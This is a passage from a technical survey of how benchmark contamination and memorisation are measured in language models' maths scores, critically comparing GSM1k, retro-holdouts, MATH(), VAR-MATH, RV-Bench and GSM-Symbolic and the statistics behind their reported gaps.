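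The results for individual models are much less reliable. For a model that scores about 80%, the gap has a 95% margin of error of about three points either way from chance alone. With the standard prompt, 17 models did significantly worse on GSM1k at the 5% level, and 12 did with the second prompt, but only five did with both: Yi-6B-Chat, Math-Shepherd, Command, Phi-1.5 and Xwin-Math-13B. Zhang and colleagues say that the general trend across families holds with both prompts, which is fair, although the gaps in the Phi and Mistral families mostly shrink with the second.

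Answer format is part of the problem. DeepSeekMath's GSM8K score rose from 18.7% to 76.0% with the second prompt, so its score with the first prompt mostly measured whether the model wrote its answers in the expected form. Claude 3 Opus also lost marks for its answer format. It scored 95.2% on the GSM1k leaderboard at Scale AI's *Math*, where people rather than a program picked out the final answers.

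Even a model with a large gap between its GSM8K and GSM1k scores could solve many problems it had never seen. Phi-2's GSM8K score was inflated, but it still got half of GSM1k right, close to the score of Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

A model with a gap near zero may still be contaminated. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the frontier models' developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or that these models may reason well enough that having seen the problems makes no difference. They lean towards the second explanation because it seems unlikely that Mistral kept GSM8K out of the training data for only its largest model, Mistral Large.

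### Why leaked problems are only part of the explanation

If leaked problems caused the drops, the models that had memorised more of GSM8K should have dropped further. Zhang and colleagues could not inspect the training data of most models, so they measured how probable each model found the text of the test set. For an item of *c* characters, made up of tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, they computed

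> (1/*c*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁).

A model usually gives higher probability to text it has trained on. Dividing the log-probability by the number of characters rather than tokens allows comparison between models that split text differently.

The rank correlation between this measure and the gap was 0.36 (*p* = 0.03). The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as *r*², but its analysis section gives it as the correlation itself. If the analysis section is right, models' ranks on this measure account for only about 13% of the variation in their ranks by gap.

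Among the exceptions, Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned the GSM8K text a relatively low probability. Its developers had trained it with a reward model that scores reasoning step by step, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model passed on GSM8K's solution patterns without the problems themselves. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although they assigned the text a high probability and their public training data contains a few GSM8K problems. So scores can be inflated without clear signs of leaked text, and a small leak does not always inflate them.

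The probability measure is also unreliable. Mixtral-8x22B and its instruction-tuned version had the lowest and highest values, though they share most of their training and had similar gaps. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) cites evidence that, in a fair comparison, such methods do little better than chance at detecting whether a text was in a model's pre-training data. The weak correlation may therefore reflect a poor measure of contamination as well as other causes of inflation.

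Those other causes include collecting training data that resembles GSM8K and choosing the final version of a model by its GSM8K score. Braun adds that GSM1k may be harder in some respect that nobody matched. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly concludes that the study supports a concern about exposure but does not rule out every explanation other than contamination.

### Retro-holdouts

Haimes and colleagues set a stricter standard for a twin. An ordinary holdout is a random part of a dataset that its makers keep back from the start. A retro-holdout is a set written later that has to pass for one. It must get through four statistical tests:

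- Models from before the original test's release score about the same on both sets.
- A language model trained to tell the two sets apart does no better than chance.
- The similarities in meaning between items follow the same pattern in both sets.
- People shown two old items and one new one cannot pick out the new one.

Haimes and colleagues wrote a retro-holdout for one category of TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. They left out the questions that were chosen for TruthfulQA because an early version of GPT-3 got them wrong, since matching those would have required that version, which is no longer available. The new set passed all four tests. Of the 20 models they compared, some scored up to 16 points lower on it than on the original, and GPT-4 scored 11.1 points lower. Frontier models that showed little sign of overfitting on arithmetic therefore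 did show signs of it here, perhaps because remembering an answer helps more with a question of fact than with a calculation the model can do anyway.

Passing the tests means only that they showed no significant difference. In the difficulty test, the three older models' scores differed by 1.2 to 3.3 points between the sets, with margins of error of 2.8 to 8.0 points. The test could have missed a difficulty shift of several points, although such a shift would be unlikely to explain a 16-point difference in scores.

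Haimes and colleagues also ran their text-based tests on the 50 GSM1k problems that Scale AI had published, and found them slightly distinguishable from GSM8K. But Zhang and colleagues later said that an earlier published list mistakenly included problems from an unfinished version, so the result may not apply to the final 1,205 problems.

### Using a twin to judge generated variants

Template variants stay much closer to the core. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), for example, puts new names and numbers into 100 of GSM8K's test problems. A model that learned the method for one of them from a leaked solution can reuse it on the variant, so the gap between core and variant scores does not include that part of the inflation. A new problem written by a person is not based on a particular core item and need not follow an existing template.

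The twin can therefore be used to check a set of template variants. If a model does equally well on GSM8K and GSM1k but loses ten points on the variants, the variants are probably harder than GSM8K, or faulty. If it loses points on GSM1k but not on the variants, the variants may be too similar to GSM8K to reveal that its GSM8K score is inflated. Comparing GSM8K with GSM1k won't reveal heavy training on GSM8K-style problems, however, because such training raises both scores.

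Writing a matching test afterwards is also expensive. Scale AI paid its annotators about $180,000, at $20 to $25 an hour. Counting the work on discarded problems and difficulty checks, that is about $150, or six to seven and a half hours of work, for each problem in the final set. Braun recommends that makers of new benchmarks hold back a random share of the items from the start. The two parts then differ only by chance, so they don't have to be matched later.

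### Release and ageing

Scale AI released only 50 of the problems, but to test a closed model it had to send the questions to the developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to train on them, but kept a few finished problems out of GSM1k in case any did. They promised to release the full set by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95% accuracy.

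The test was nearly saturated by the time Scale AI retired its leaderboard in January 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 96.6%, and Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, had 95.6%. The data files appeared around March 2025 in Scale AI's *gsm1k* repository on Hugging Face. Zhang and colleagues had promised the permissive MIT licence, but the licence field in the files' metadata is empty, and Braun treats the set as one that others may not redistribute.

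Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for the models of 2025 or 2026. Braun planned one on three small open models but has not run it. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) assumes GSM8K was probably in the training data of the small open models it tests, and gives the four arithmetic operations new meanings in each problem so that remembered answers are wrong. GSM1k may now have the same weakness as GSM8K. If a model trained after March 2025 scores equally well on both, it may have seen both.

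## MATH(): each problem rewritten as a program

Templates take time to build, but producing new variants from them then takes almost no effort. Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024) built templates for MATH in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*. MATH is a set of 12,500 problems in the style of high-school mathematics competitions, 5,000 of them for testing. They called the result MATH(), written like a function in a programming language. Every model they tested lost more than half its score on MATH(), but much of that loss may come from their scoring method and from the questions in the variants.

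### From a problem to three functions

Srivastava and colleagues at Consequent AI wrote each template by hand as three short Python functions: `inputs` draws the random values, `problem` puts them into the question, and `solution` computes the answer.

The seed combines a hash of the month, such as "Dec-2023", with a hash of the original question and answer. A hash is a number that a fixed procedure computes from a piece of text. Each item therefore gets a new seed every month without anyone choosing it. This is sensible because an evaluator who could try several seeds might pick the snapshot on which their preferred model did best.

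The code stays private. Srivastava and colleagues published the snapshots for October, November and December 2023 and planned to release three more each quarter. Anyone can run a published snapshot in the software that already runs MATH. A model trained on one snapshot will not learn the answers to the next, though it may still learn the solution patterns.

One MATH problem shuffles the letters of the word SIXTEEN and asks for the probability that the two E's are not next to each other. Suppose a word has *n* letters, exactly two of them E's. The E's are equally likely to land on any pair of positions. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and in *n* − 1 of them the positions are neighbours, so

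> P(together) = (*n* − 1) ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)/2] = 2/*n*
>
> P(apart) = 1 − 2/*n* = (*n* − 2)/*n*.

SIXTEEN has seven letters, so the answer is 5/7. For the variants, `inputs` draws a length between 6 and 16 and fills the places around "EE" with random capitals. QTEEMBRK, for example, has eight letters, so the answer is 6/8, which `solution` reduces to 3/4.

GPT-4 solved the original and one of the three variants. The formula is the same each time, but the variants are probably harder. LLMs read tokens rather than single letters, so counting the letters in a meaningless string adds difficulty. The random strings also tend to repeat letters other than E. A 12-letter string has an 88% chance of at least one such repeat. The repeats cancel out of the answer, but a solver who counts arrangements, as MATH's own solution does, has to work that out. However, about one string in 11 should have seven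 letters, and a memorised answer of 5/7 is still correct for those.

### Functional accuracy and the reasoning gap

Srivastava and colleagues did not simply average a model's scores on the snapshots. Their "functional accuracy" is the share of items that the model gets right in the original version and in every snapshot. The "reasoning gap" is the relative drop from ordinary accuracy:

> reasoning gap = (static accuracy − functional accuracy) ÷ static accuracy,

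where static accuracy is the score on the original items.

GPT-4 solved 1,299 of the 5,000 original items (25.98%) and 541 under the functional rule (10.82%). This fall of 15.2 percentage points is a reasoning gap of 58.35%, the smallest of any model tested. The largest was 80.31%. The open models scored between 1.86% and 12.28% on the original items and between 0.52% and 4.34% under the functional rule.

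These figures come from 2,060 converted problems, 41.2% of the test set. Srivastava and colleagues chose them to include every problem that at least one of their models had solved in its original form. The other problems could not affect the result, because a model that gets the original wrong fails the functional rule however it answers the variants. The reasoning gap therefore counts only losses and cannot be negative. Barker and colleagues' conditional drops on GSM8K have the same limitation.

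Some converted problems never changed, because the original was either already fully general or too specific to vary. These account for 239 of the 541 problems that GPT-4 solved in all three snapshots. If GPT-4 answers an identical question the same way each time, these 239 are all the unvaried problems it solved. Removing them from both totals leaves 1,060 solved originals, of which GPT-4 also solved 302 in all three snapshots, a gap of 71.5%. The published gap of 58.35% is lower because it includes the unvaried problems, on which the gap is zero.

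### What the all-snapshots rule does by itself

Imagine a model that has memorised nothing. It solves each new version of a problem with a probability of 75%, independently of how it did on the others, and the original is no easier than the variants. Its true core-variant gap is zero. But to get credit for an item under the functional rule, it has to succeed four times in a row:

> static accuracy = 0.75
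>
> functional accuracy = 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.316
>
> reasoning gap = 1 − 0.316/0.75 = 1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%.

This is almost exactly GPT-4's result. At a success rate of 58%, the same calculation gives a gap of 80%, so inconsistency alone could explain the whole published range of gaps.

The rule also affects comparisons within MATH, which sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty. The reasoning gap grew with the level, and Srivastava and colleagues took this as a sign that models rely more on memorisation for harder problems. But the imaginary model would show a gap of 27% on problems it solves 90% of the time and 88% on problems it solves half the time, so the gap should grow somewhat with difficulty even without memorisation.

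A later benchmark can be used to measure the effect of such a rule on real models. In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) turned problems from three American mathematics competitions into templates and generated up to five variants of each. Their "loose" score is the average over all variants, and their "strict" score counts a problem only if the model gets every variant right. The table shows the relative drop in score from the original problems, averaged over the six small open models tested (7 billion parameters each).

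| Competition | Drop in strict score | Drop in loose score |
|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 48% | 15% |
| AIME 2024 | 59% | 16% |
| AIME 2025 | 73% | 14% |

Yao and colleagues recommend the strict score, which counts a problem as solved only if the model answers every variant correctly, and they report the larger drops it produces in their abstract. That requirement accounts for between two-thirds and four-fifths of those drops. For Light-R1-7B, one of the six models, it accounts for almost all of the fall on AIME 2024. The model scored 40.8% on the original problems and 40.6% on average across the variants, but its strict score was 23.8%.

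A strict score is useful because a user may care whether a model can solve a type of problem reliably, and a model is less likely to pass five tests by luck than one. But the strict score on variants needs to be compared with a strict score on the core. The evaluator could give the model the unchanged original the same number of times, with the same random sampling of replies, and count it as solved only if every reply is right. The difference between the two strict scores would then exclude most of the model's ordinary inconsistency.

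### The gap after a single snapshot

Srivastava and colleagues have good evidence that inconsistency alone does not explain their gap. If errors were independent, the gap of the imaginary 75% model would grow from 25% with one snapshot to 44% with two and 58% with three. They recalculated the gap for every choice of one or two of their three snapshots. The gap was already close to its final value with one snapshot, rose slightly with the second and hardly moved with the third. A model must therefore have failed the variants fairly consistently on most of the items it lost.

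They concluded that a model that solves an item in all versions has done so by reasoning, and they described the scale as running from "gap-0 being true reasoning" to "gap-100 being full memorization". Interpreting a gap of 0 as reasoning is plausible for items that really vary. However, a gap of 100 does not establish full memorisation, because a model can fail every variant of a problem it never memorised.

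If the template always produces harder problems than the original, even a model that has not memorised the original answer will show a gap. The gap will appear after one snapshot and stay the same after three, just as it would for a model that had memorised the answer. Adding snapshots reduces the effect of chance, but it cannot separate score inflation from a shift in difficulty.

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) show in *LPDS* how much the choice of numbers and names can matter. They took 100 templates from each of three existing sets, two of which cover finance and engineering, and searched for the fillings that made each template hardest for a given model. They guided the search by measuring how far the model's response was, in wording or in internal activations, from its responses to variants it had solved. Accuracy fell by up to five times as much as it did on randomly drawn variants,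 although the templates and their solution procedures were the same. When they read the responses, they found that the moderately distant ones typically contained small arithmetic mistakes and the most distant ones often went badly wrong. Because the search targeted failures, the results don't measure how hard an average variant is. They do show that variants requiring the same reasoning can differ in difficulty, at least for the older open models they used.

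A model can also solve an original problem with a shortcut that works only on that problem. One MATH problem uses Euler's polynomial *n*² − *n* + 41 and asks for the smallest positive *n* at which the values at *n* and *n* + 1 share a factor greater than 1. The answer is 41, which appears in the question. In general, if the constant is odd, the answer is its smallest prime factor. With 35 in place of 41, the answer is 5, since the values at 5 and 6 are 55 and 65. A model that repeats the constant will therefore solve the original but get the version with 35 wrong, whether or not it has seen the problem before. Srivastava and colleagues found that models could solve the original but none could solve the variants.

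Their best evidence for memorisation comes from items with a faulty key. The equation √(3*x* + 6) = *x* + 2 has two solutions, −2 and 1, and the question asks for all of them, but the benchmark's key lists only 1. Another key includes the words "square inches" where the question doesn't ask for them. Some models matched faulty keys like these but didn't match the correct keys in the variants. Matching a faulty key suggests memorisation more strongly than matching a correct one, though a careless solver could also miss the −2. Such items also widen the gap, because a model that got credit for a wrong answer on the benchmark loses it on the corrected variants.

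### The spinner problem

Srivastava and colleagues use a problem about two spinners to show a model reaching the right answer without sound reasoning. Spinner I has four equal sections labelled 2, 3, 4 and 5, and spinner II has five labelled 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The task is to find the probability that the product of the two results is a two-digit even number. All the labels on spinner II are odd, so spinner I has to land on 2 or 4. Seven of the 20 combinations give a two-digit even product, so the answer is 7/20.

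GPT-4 solved this version, but on each of the three snapshots it replied "NO SOLUTION", the reply it had been told to give if it did not know the answer. Srivastava and colleagues inferred that its original answer had been "adding spurious accuracy". The code they printed for the variants suggests another explanation.

The code first draws four labels for spinner I. It then adds between zero and five more, but the text of the question always refers to "four equal sections". If the six possibilities are equally likely, five variants out of six list more labels than the spinner has sections. An invented example that follows the printed rules has these labels:

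> Spinner I, "four equal sections": 37, 52, 81406, 76, 18 and 64
>
> Spinner II, five equal sections: 23, 71, 45, 9 and 87

The problem is now to find the probability that the product is a four-digit even number. `solution` uses all six labels on spinner I, so 14 of the 30 combinations work and it returns 7/15. A solver who follows the word "four" and uses only the first four labels gets 8 out of 20, or 2/5. Strictly speaking, the question has no answer, because a spinner with four sections cannot carry six labels. If GPT-4 received a question like this, "NO SOLUTION" was a reasonable reply.

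The example also contains larger numbers than the original. The code draws the target length of the product from 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 digits, so the target is longer than in the original four times in five. At the top of the range, the labels have up to five digits and there can be 45 combinations to check. A solver can often, but not always, estimate the number of digits without multiplying exactly. One label can be any number up to 100,000 regardless of the target, which is how 81406 can appear among two-digit numbers.

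Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their generators might produce excessively large numbers, of ten digits or more, on "rare occasions", but this template regularly produces large numbers. GSM-Symbolic raises a similar question about larger numbers, though its arithmetic is much simpler.

The paper printed two templates in full, and one of them, the spinner problem, has an uncorrected mismatch between its text and its answer key. One template is too few to judge all 2,060 fairly, and the printed code may differ from the code that ran, since the listing for the SIXTEEN problem has a stray colon that would stop it from running. Because the code is private, people outside the company can look for such mistakes only in the published snapshots and cannot check how common they are.

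### No written working

Srivastava and colleagues gave the models a few worked examples in the prompt but did not use chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Without written reasoning, every calculation is harder, especially long ones. A model may be able to count seven combinations out of 20 in a single step but be unable to count 14 out of 30.

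Some models, including Claude 2.1 and Mistral's models, wrote out their steps anyway, and the marking program handled this badly. It could also reject a correct answer for its form, such as "9 choose 2" instead of 36. These errors also lower scores on the original problems, but under the functional rule a model loses the item if even one of its four replies is badly formatted.

The paper says that better prompting would probably shrink the gaps. The gaps are best read as showing how early-2024 models performed when they had to answer almost immediately.

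### RV-Bench: the same idea with written working

In *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment while avoiding several of these problems. Their benchmark, RV-Bench, appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. Like MATH(), it turns each problem into a short program that draws values, computes the answer and writes the question. Half of its 230 programs come from MATH's test set. The team adapted the other half from programming puzzles on the practice website LeetCode, rewriting them as mathematics questions. Each program produced five variants, 1,150 in all.

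The prompts contained four examples with step-by-step solutions. The team picked the original problems at random, rather than from those that models had already solved, so a model's score could rise as well as fall. They report plain accuracy on the variants and the share of problems for which a model got all five variants right. The table shows six of the 33 models.

| Model | MATH originals | MATH variants | All five MATH variants | LeetCode originals | LeetCode variants |
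|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 97.4% | 92.5% | 82.6% | 82.6% | 77.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 92.5% | 85.2% | 80.0% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.6% | 85.0% | 72.2% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 76.7% | 57.4% | 61.7% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 87.8% | 72.7% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 37.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 39.1% | 24.5% | 6.1% | 34.8% | 21.6% |

All 33 models did worse on both kinds of variant. On the MATH half, the gaps run from 4.5 to 15.1 points, far smaller than the drops in MATH(). For GPT-4o, the relative drop is 8% in plain accuracy and 31% if all five variants have to be right. These results also support Srivastava and colleagues' reply about consistent failure. GPT-4o solved all five variants of 57.4% of problems, but would have done so for only 0.767⁵ ≈ 27% if its errors had been independent, so its failures are concentrated in particular templates.

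Qwen2.5-Math's results offer some evidence that the remaining gap is due to memorisation. The model scored more than four points above GPT-4o on the MATH originals and four points below it on the variants, and a difficulty shift that affected all models equally could not reverse their order. But with 115 problems the margins of error are several points wide, and a small model may be less accurate with awkward numbers.

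The LeetCode half, however, suggests that memorised originals did not cause the gap. The team included it because models were unlikely to have been trained on these puzzles as mathematics questions, so memorisation should produce a smaller gap there. Averaged over the 33 models, the gap is 9.9 points on MATH and 9.8 on LeetCode. One possible reason is that the LeetCode "originals" use the values from the website's own examples, which may be easier than random ones. Another is that those examples are public, with their answers, so models could have learned them from the website.

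### Did RV-Bench keep the difficulty constant?

To keep difficulty from shifting, RV-Bench's annotators fixed any value that strongly affected a problem's complexity and used narrower ranges for harder problems. Even so, one of the examples Hong and colleagues use to explain the procedure gets harder. The original problem is to find the probability that two dice sum to 4, which can happen in three ways. The variant is to find the probability that three dice sum to 9, which can happen in 25 ways. The template also allows four dice, which can sum to 14 in 146 ways.

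In another example, the original is a right triangle with shorter sides of 10 and 24, so its longest side is exactly 26. The solver needs a cosine, which is 10/26. The variants draw both shorter sides at random between 5 and 30, so the longest side is usually not a whole number. With sides of 16 and 10, the exact cosine is 8/√89, but the answer key has 0.85. RV-Bench marks answers by strict string matching, so unless the question says to round, a model can give the exact value and be marked wrong.

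To check that the arithmetic had not become harder, the team sorted the errors of five models by type. Numerical mistakes made up about a quarter of all errors on the originals and about a quarter on the variants. From this they concluded that numerical difficulty did not affect their findings. But a constant share of a larger number of errors means more numerical mistakes. Combining these shares with the accuracy figures gives the rates:

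| Model | Numerical mistakes per 100 originals | Numerical mistakes per 100 variants | Gap over both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.4 | 9.2 | 9.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 7.7 points |

DeepSeek-R1's rate nearly doubled, but the increase is uncertain because the model made only five such mistakes on the originals. On these figures, extra numerical mistakes account for about a fifth of GPT-4o's gap and a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's. The team was right that arithmetic is not the main cause, but it is not negligible. This check would mostly miss errors on the dice problem, because a solver who overlooks some of the 25 combinations may have made a logical error rather than a numerical one.

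### Do stronger reasoning models close the gap?

Stronger models generally lose less accuracy on the MATH variants. Across the 33 models, Hong and colleagues found a correlation of −0.72 between accuracy on these variants and the size of the drop. For the LeetCode half, the correlation was only −0.14, too weak to show a clear relationship.

Training a model to reason at length before it answers does not seem to remove the gap. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 lost 4.9 and 7.5 points on the MATH half, while DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, lost 4.5. DeepSeek-R1 solved all 115 originals but got 43 of the 575 variants wrong. About two-thirds of those errors came from seven templates, and it solved at most one of the five variants of each. o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o also each had seven templates for which they solved the original but at most one variant. The totals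 do not show whether these are largely the same seven templates. If they are, a wrong answer key, a formatting problem or an unusually hard range of values is a likelier cause than memorisation by four different models.

On the competition problems in VAR-MATH, the strongest models of mid-2025 came closer to scoring as well on the variants as on the originals. Four of them, including o4-mini-high and a newer DeepSeek-R1, had perfect scores on the AMC 2023 originals and lost between 0.2 and 1.8 points on the average variant. They lost 2.8 to 4.8 points on AIME 2024, and 6.3 to 6.9 on AIME 2025. Leaked answers would more likely have caused a larger drop on AIME 2024, since its problems had been public for a year longer. This is weak evidence because each AIME set has only 30 problems, but it favours the explanation that the variants are somewhat harder than the originals over memorisation.

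## GSM-Symbolic: new names and numbers in the same problems

RV-Bench's five variants of each problem are enough to estimate an average score but too few to show how much the score varies between snapshots. For *GSM-Symbolic*, researchers at Apple produced 50 snapshots, each containing the same 100 GSM8K problems with new names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the variants than on the originals, and the researchers took this as a sign that language models do not really reason. Two later statistical critiques found that the drop could be due to chance for most individual models, and that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals.

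### From 100 problems to 5,000

The Apple team picked 100 problems at random from GSM8K's test set and wrote a template for each. In one of the original problems, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total number of toys to 62. The solver must find how many balls were in the tube, which is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.

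The template has blanks for Sophie's name, the relative (nephew, cousin or brother) and each number. Every blank has a domain, meaning the values it may take, and a condition ties the numbers together:

> blocks, animals and rings: 5 to 100 each
>
> total: 100 to 500
>
> answer: 85 to 200
>
> condition: blocks + animals + rings + answer = total

Other templates often require a division to give a whole number. Each of the 100 templates produced 50 variants, making 50 snapshots of 100 items, or 5,000 items in all. The team published the templates and the variants, so any model released since could have been trained on them.

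A program checked that each template's text contained none of the original values, and that those values met the conditions and produced the original answer. The researchers also read ten variants of each template. After testing all the models, they rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

These checks are good at catching faulty variants, but they do not test whether the variants are as easy as the originals. Sophie's numbers meet the condition, since 31 + 8 + 9 + 14 = 62. But the template could not produce her original problem, because her total of 62 is below its minimum of 100 and her answer of 14 is below its minimum of 85.

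### Results for 25 models

The team tested 21 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and four closed models from OpenAI. Each prompt contained eight worked examples with written reasoning. All models except OpenAI's o1 models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. For these models, the same question always gets the same reply, so scores differ between snapshots only because the questions differ.

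GSM-Symbolic reports that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original problems than the centre of their variant distribution, though its full results table gives 22. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, with 95.0% on the originals and an average of 94.9% across the variant sets. The paper also reports results for six models when only the names or only the numbers were changed.

| Model | Originals | New names | New numbers | Both |
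|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B IT | 87.0% | 88.6% | 83.1% | 79.1% |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| Phi-3-small | 89.0% | 88.4% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 89.1% | 84.9% | 82.1% |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0% | 81.0% | 77.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 75.6% | 75.5% | 74.6% |

("IT" marks the instruction-tuned version of a Gemma model, the one trained to follow requests.)

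New names did not lower scores on average, and five of the six models scored slightly higher with them. This does not rule out memorisation, because the answers stayed the same. New numbers lowered the scores of four models by 2.7 to 5.3 points.

Oddly, Phi-3-medium's score fell by 6.5 points when both the names and the numbers changed, but did not fall when only one of them did. Perhaps familiar names and a familiar story help a model retrieve the method even when the numbers are new. The numbers in the two sets may also have differed in difficulty.

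### What the Apple team inferred

*GSM-Symbolic* offers contamination as one explanation for the drop, but its main conclusion is about reasoning, which it defines as using logical steps to reach a new goal rather than repeating steps seen before. The abstract hypothesises that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data. The concluding section is a little softer, saying the models' reasoning "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching".

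Part of the evidence came from problems with added clauses, which change the task itself, and the rest came from the lower scores with new numbers and the variation between snapshots. A pupil who understands Sophie's problem should still be able to solve it when Sophie gets another name, so the team expected scores to be nearly the same on every snapshot. Instead, they found what they called "unwarranted variance", with a gap between the best and worst snapshots of more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B IT and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini.

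### How much variation to expect by chance

If a model has a 90% chance of solving each item, its score on 100 items has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Across 50 snapshots, the best and worst scores will on average be about 2.25 standard errors above and below the mean, so the expected spread is about 13 points. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 4 points and the expected spread is 18. Gemma 2 9B IT and Phi-3.5-mini averaged 79% and 82%, so their spreads of 12 and 15 points are, if anything, smaller than expected.

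Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made this objection in 2025, in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. They also noticed that the scores varied less than the simple formula predicts, and suggested that this was because some templates are harder than others. If *p*ₜ is the chance that the model solves a random variant of template *t*, the variance of the number of correct answers in a snapshot is

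> Σ *p*ₜ(1 − *p*ₜ).

A template that the model always solves adds nothing to this sum, and nor does one it never solves. Only the templates in between make the score move. Three imaginary models with the same average accuracy of 90% show how much this matters:

| Chance of solving each of the 100 templates | Standard deviation between snapshots | Expected spread of 50 snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for all | 3.0 points | 13 points |
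| 100% for 80 of them, 50% for 20 | 2.2 points | 10 points |
| 100% for 90 of them, 0% for 10 | 0 | 0 |

Real templates differ a lot. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models. For Gemma 2 27B IT, they found 56 templates on which the model got either every version right, including the original, or every version wrong.

The Apple team replied to Ivanova and colleagues in a later version of *GSM-Symbolic*. It argued that a true reasoner should match the last row of the table, because someone who understands a problem can solve it with any names in it. It accepted that people make slips, but expected very few in simple arithmetic done on paper. The best evidence for this view comes from the set that changes only the names. The arithmetic there is the same as in the originals and decoding was greedy, so only the names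 can have caused the variation in scores between snapshots, which had a standard deviation of 1.3 to 2.1 points.

The models are inconsistent, and whether the variance is "unwarranted" depends on what one expects of a reasoner. The variance is not evidence of overfitting, because a model that had never seen GSM8K but made occasional mistakes would vary between snapshots in the same way.

### Is the drop larger than chance?

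The Apple team tested the drop with a one-sample t-test, which compares the mean of the 50 snapshot scores with the core score and treats the core score as exact. Gemma 2 9B IT's snapshot scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so their mean has a standard error of 3.0/√50 ≈ 0.42 points. Its 7.9-point drop is almost 19 standard errors. Nearly every model's change was significant on this test.

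But the core score is also subject to luck, because it comes from a single set of 100 questions. If the originals are no different from the variants, the core set is in effect a 51st variant set, and its score should typically differ from the variants' mean by about 3 points. This model's gap of 7.9 points is 2.6 times that, and would occur by chance about once in a hundred times. That is fairly good evidence of a real difference, but a drop of three or four points in a similar model would not be.

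Ivanova and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which compares the counts of right and wrong answers in the two sets. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants (Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and Phi-2), and Llama 3 8B did significantly better. The test is somewhat too conservative here because it doesn't account for both sets using the same templates.

Two of those four results are doubtful for another reason. In the results table of *GSM-Symbolic*, five instruction-tuned models match their base models exactly in both variant score and standard deviation. Gemma 7B and Gemma 7B IT, for example, both have 25.6% with a standard deviation of 3.25, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The most likely explanation is that someone copied one model's results into the other's row.

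The rerun by Długosz and colleagues supports this. Gemma 7B scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants, compared with an apparent drop of 24 points in Apple's results. Llama 3 8B lost 7.6 points, compared with an apparent gain of 13.6. One of the three significant drops and the only significant gain are therefore probably clerical errors. Długosz and colleagues suggest that their scores may differ from Apple's because of changed model files and small differences in prompting, but the largest differences are all in the duplicated rows.

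Ivanova and colleagues also tested whether models in general do worse on the variants. They chose seven reasonably independent models, because related models tend to succeed and fail together, and applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for the direction and relative size of each model's change. The two-sided *p*-value was 0.047 with the largest model of each family and 0.078 with the smallest. They called this weak evidence of a general decline, whatever its cause.

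The Apple team conceded that its results are not significant under these assumptions. It also said that extensive statistical testing would add little to the paper's main point. That claim is hard to accept because the argument starts from a drop in scores.

### Fifty variants of one problem are not fifty observations

Długosz and colleagues could take the templates into account because they had every answer from their own rerun, whereas Ivanova and colleagues had only each model's total scores.

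If a model cannot work out Sophie's problem, it will probably fail most of its 50 variants, and after the first ten failures the other 40 add little information. Apple's figures for Gemma 2 9B IT allow a rough estimate of how little. With equally hard templates, its standard deviation between snapshots would have been 4.1 points, and it was actually 3.0. This implies that about 46% of the variance in right and wrong answers lies between templates (the intraclass correlation, *ρ*). The usual formula for the effective number of independent observations then gives

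> 5,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.46) ≈ 210.

As a measure of how well the model solves problems of this kind in general, the 5,000 variants are worth about 210 unrelated problems.

When the aim is to compare variants with originals, however, shared templates are useful, because an evaluator can compare each original with variants of the same problem. Długosz and colleagues did this with a mixed model, fitted separately to each language model's answers:

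> log-odds of a correct answer = *a* + *b* × variant + *u*ₜ

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. "Variant" is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, so *b*, the quantity being tested, measures how the odds change from originals to variants. The random effect *u*ₜ gives each template its own level of difficulty. The fitting procedure assumes that these levels follow a normal distribution and estimates its width. A template that the model always fails gets a very low *u*ₜ, so its 50 wrong answers no longer count as 50 separate pieces of evidence that variants are hard.

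For the base version of Gemma 2 9B, the odds ratio *e*ᵇ was 0.43. If the model's odds of answering a template's original question correctly are 4 to 1 (80%), its odds on a variant are 1.7 to 1 (63%). The difference between templates is much larger. The model's odds on a template one standard deviation easier than average are about 24 times its odds on an average template.

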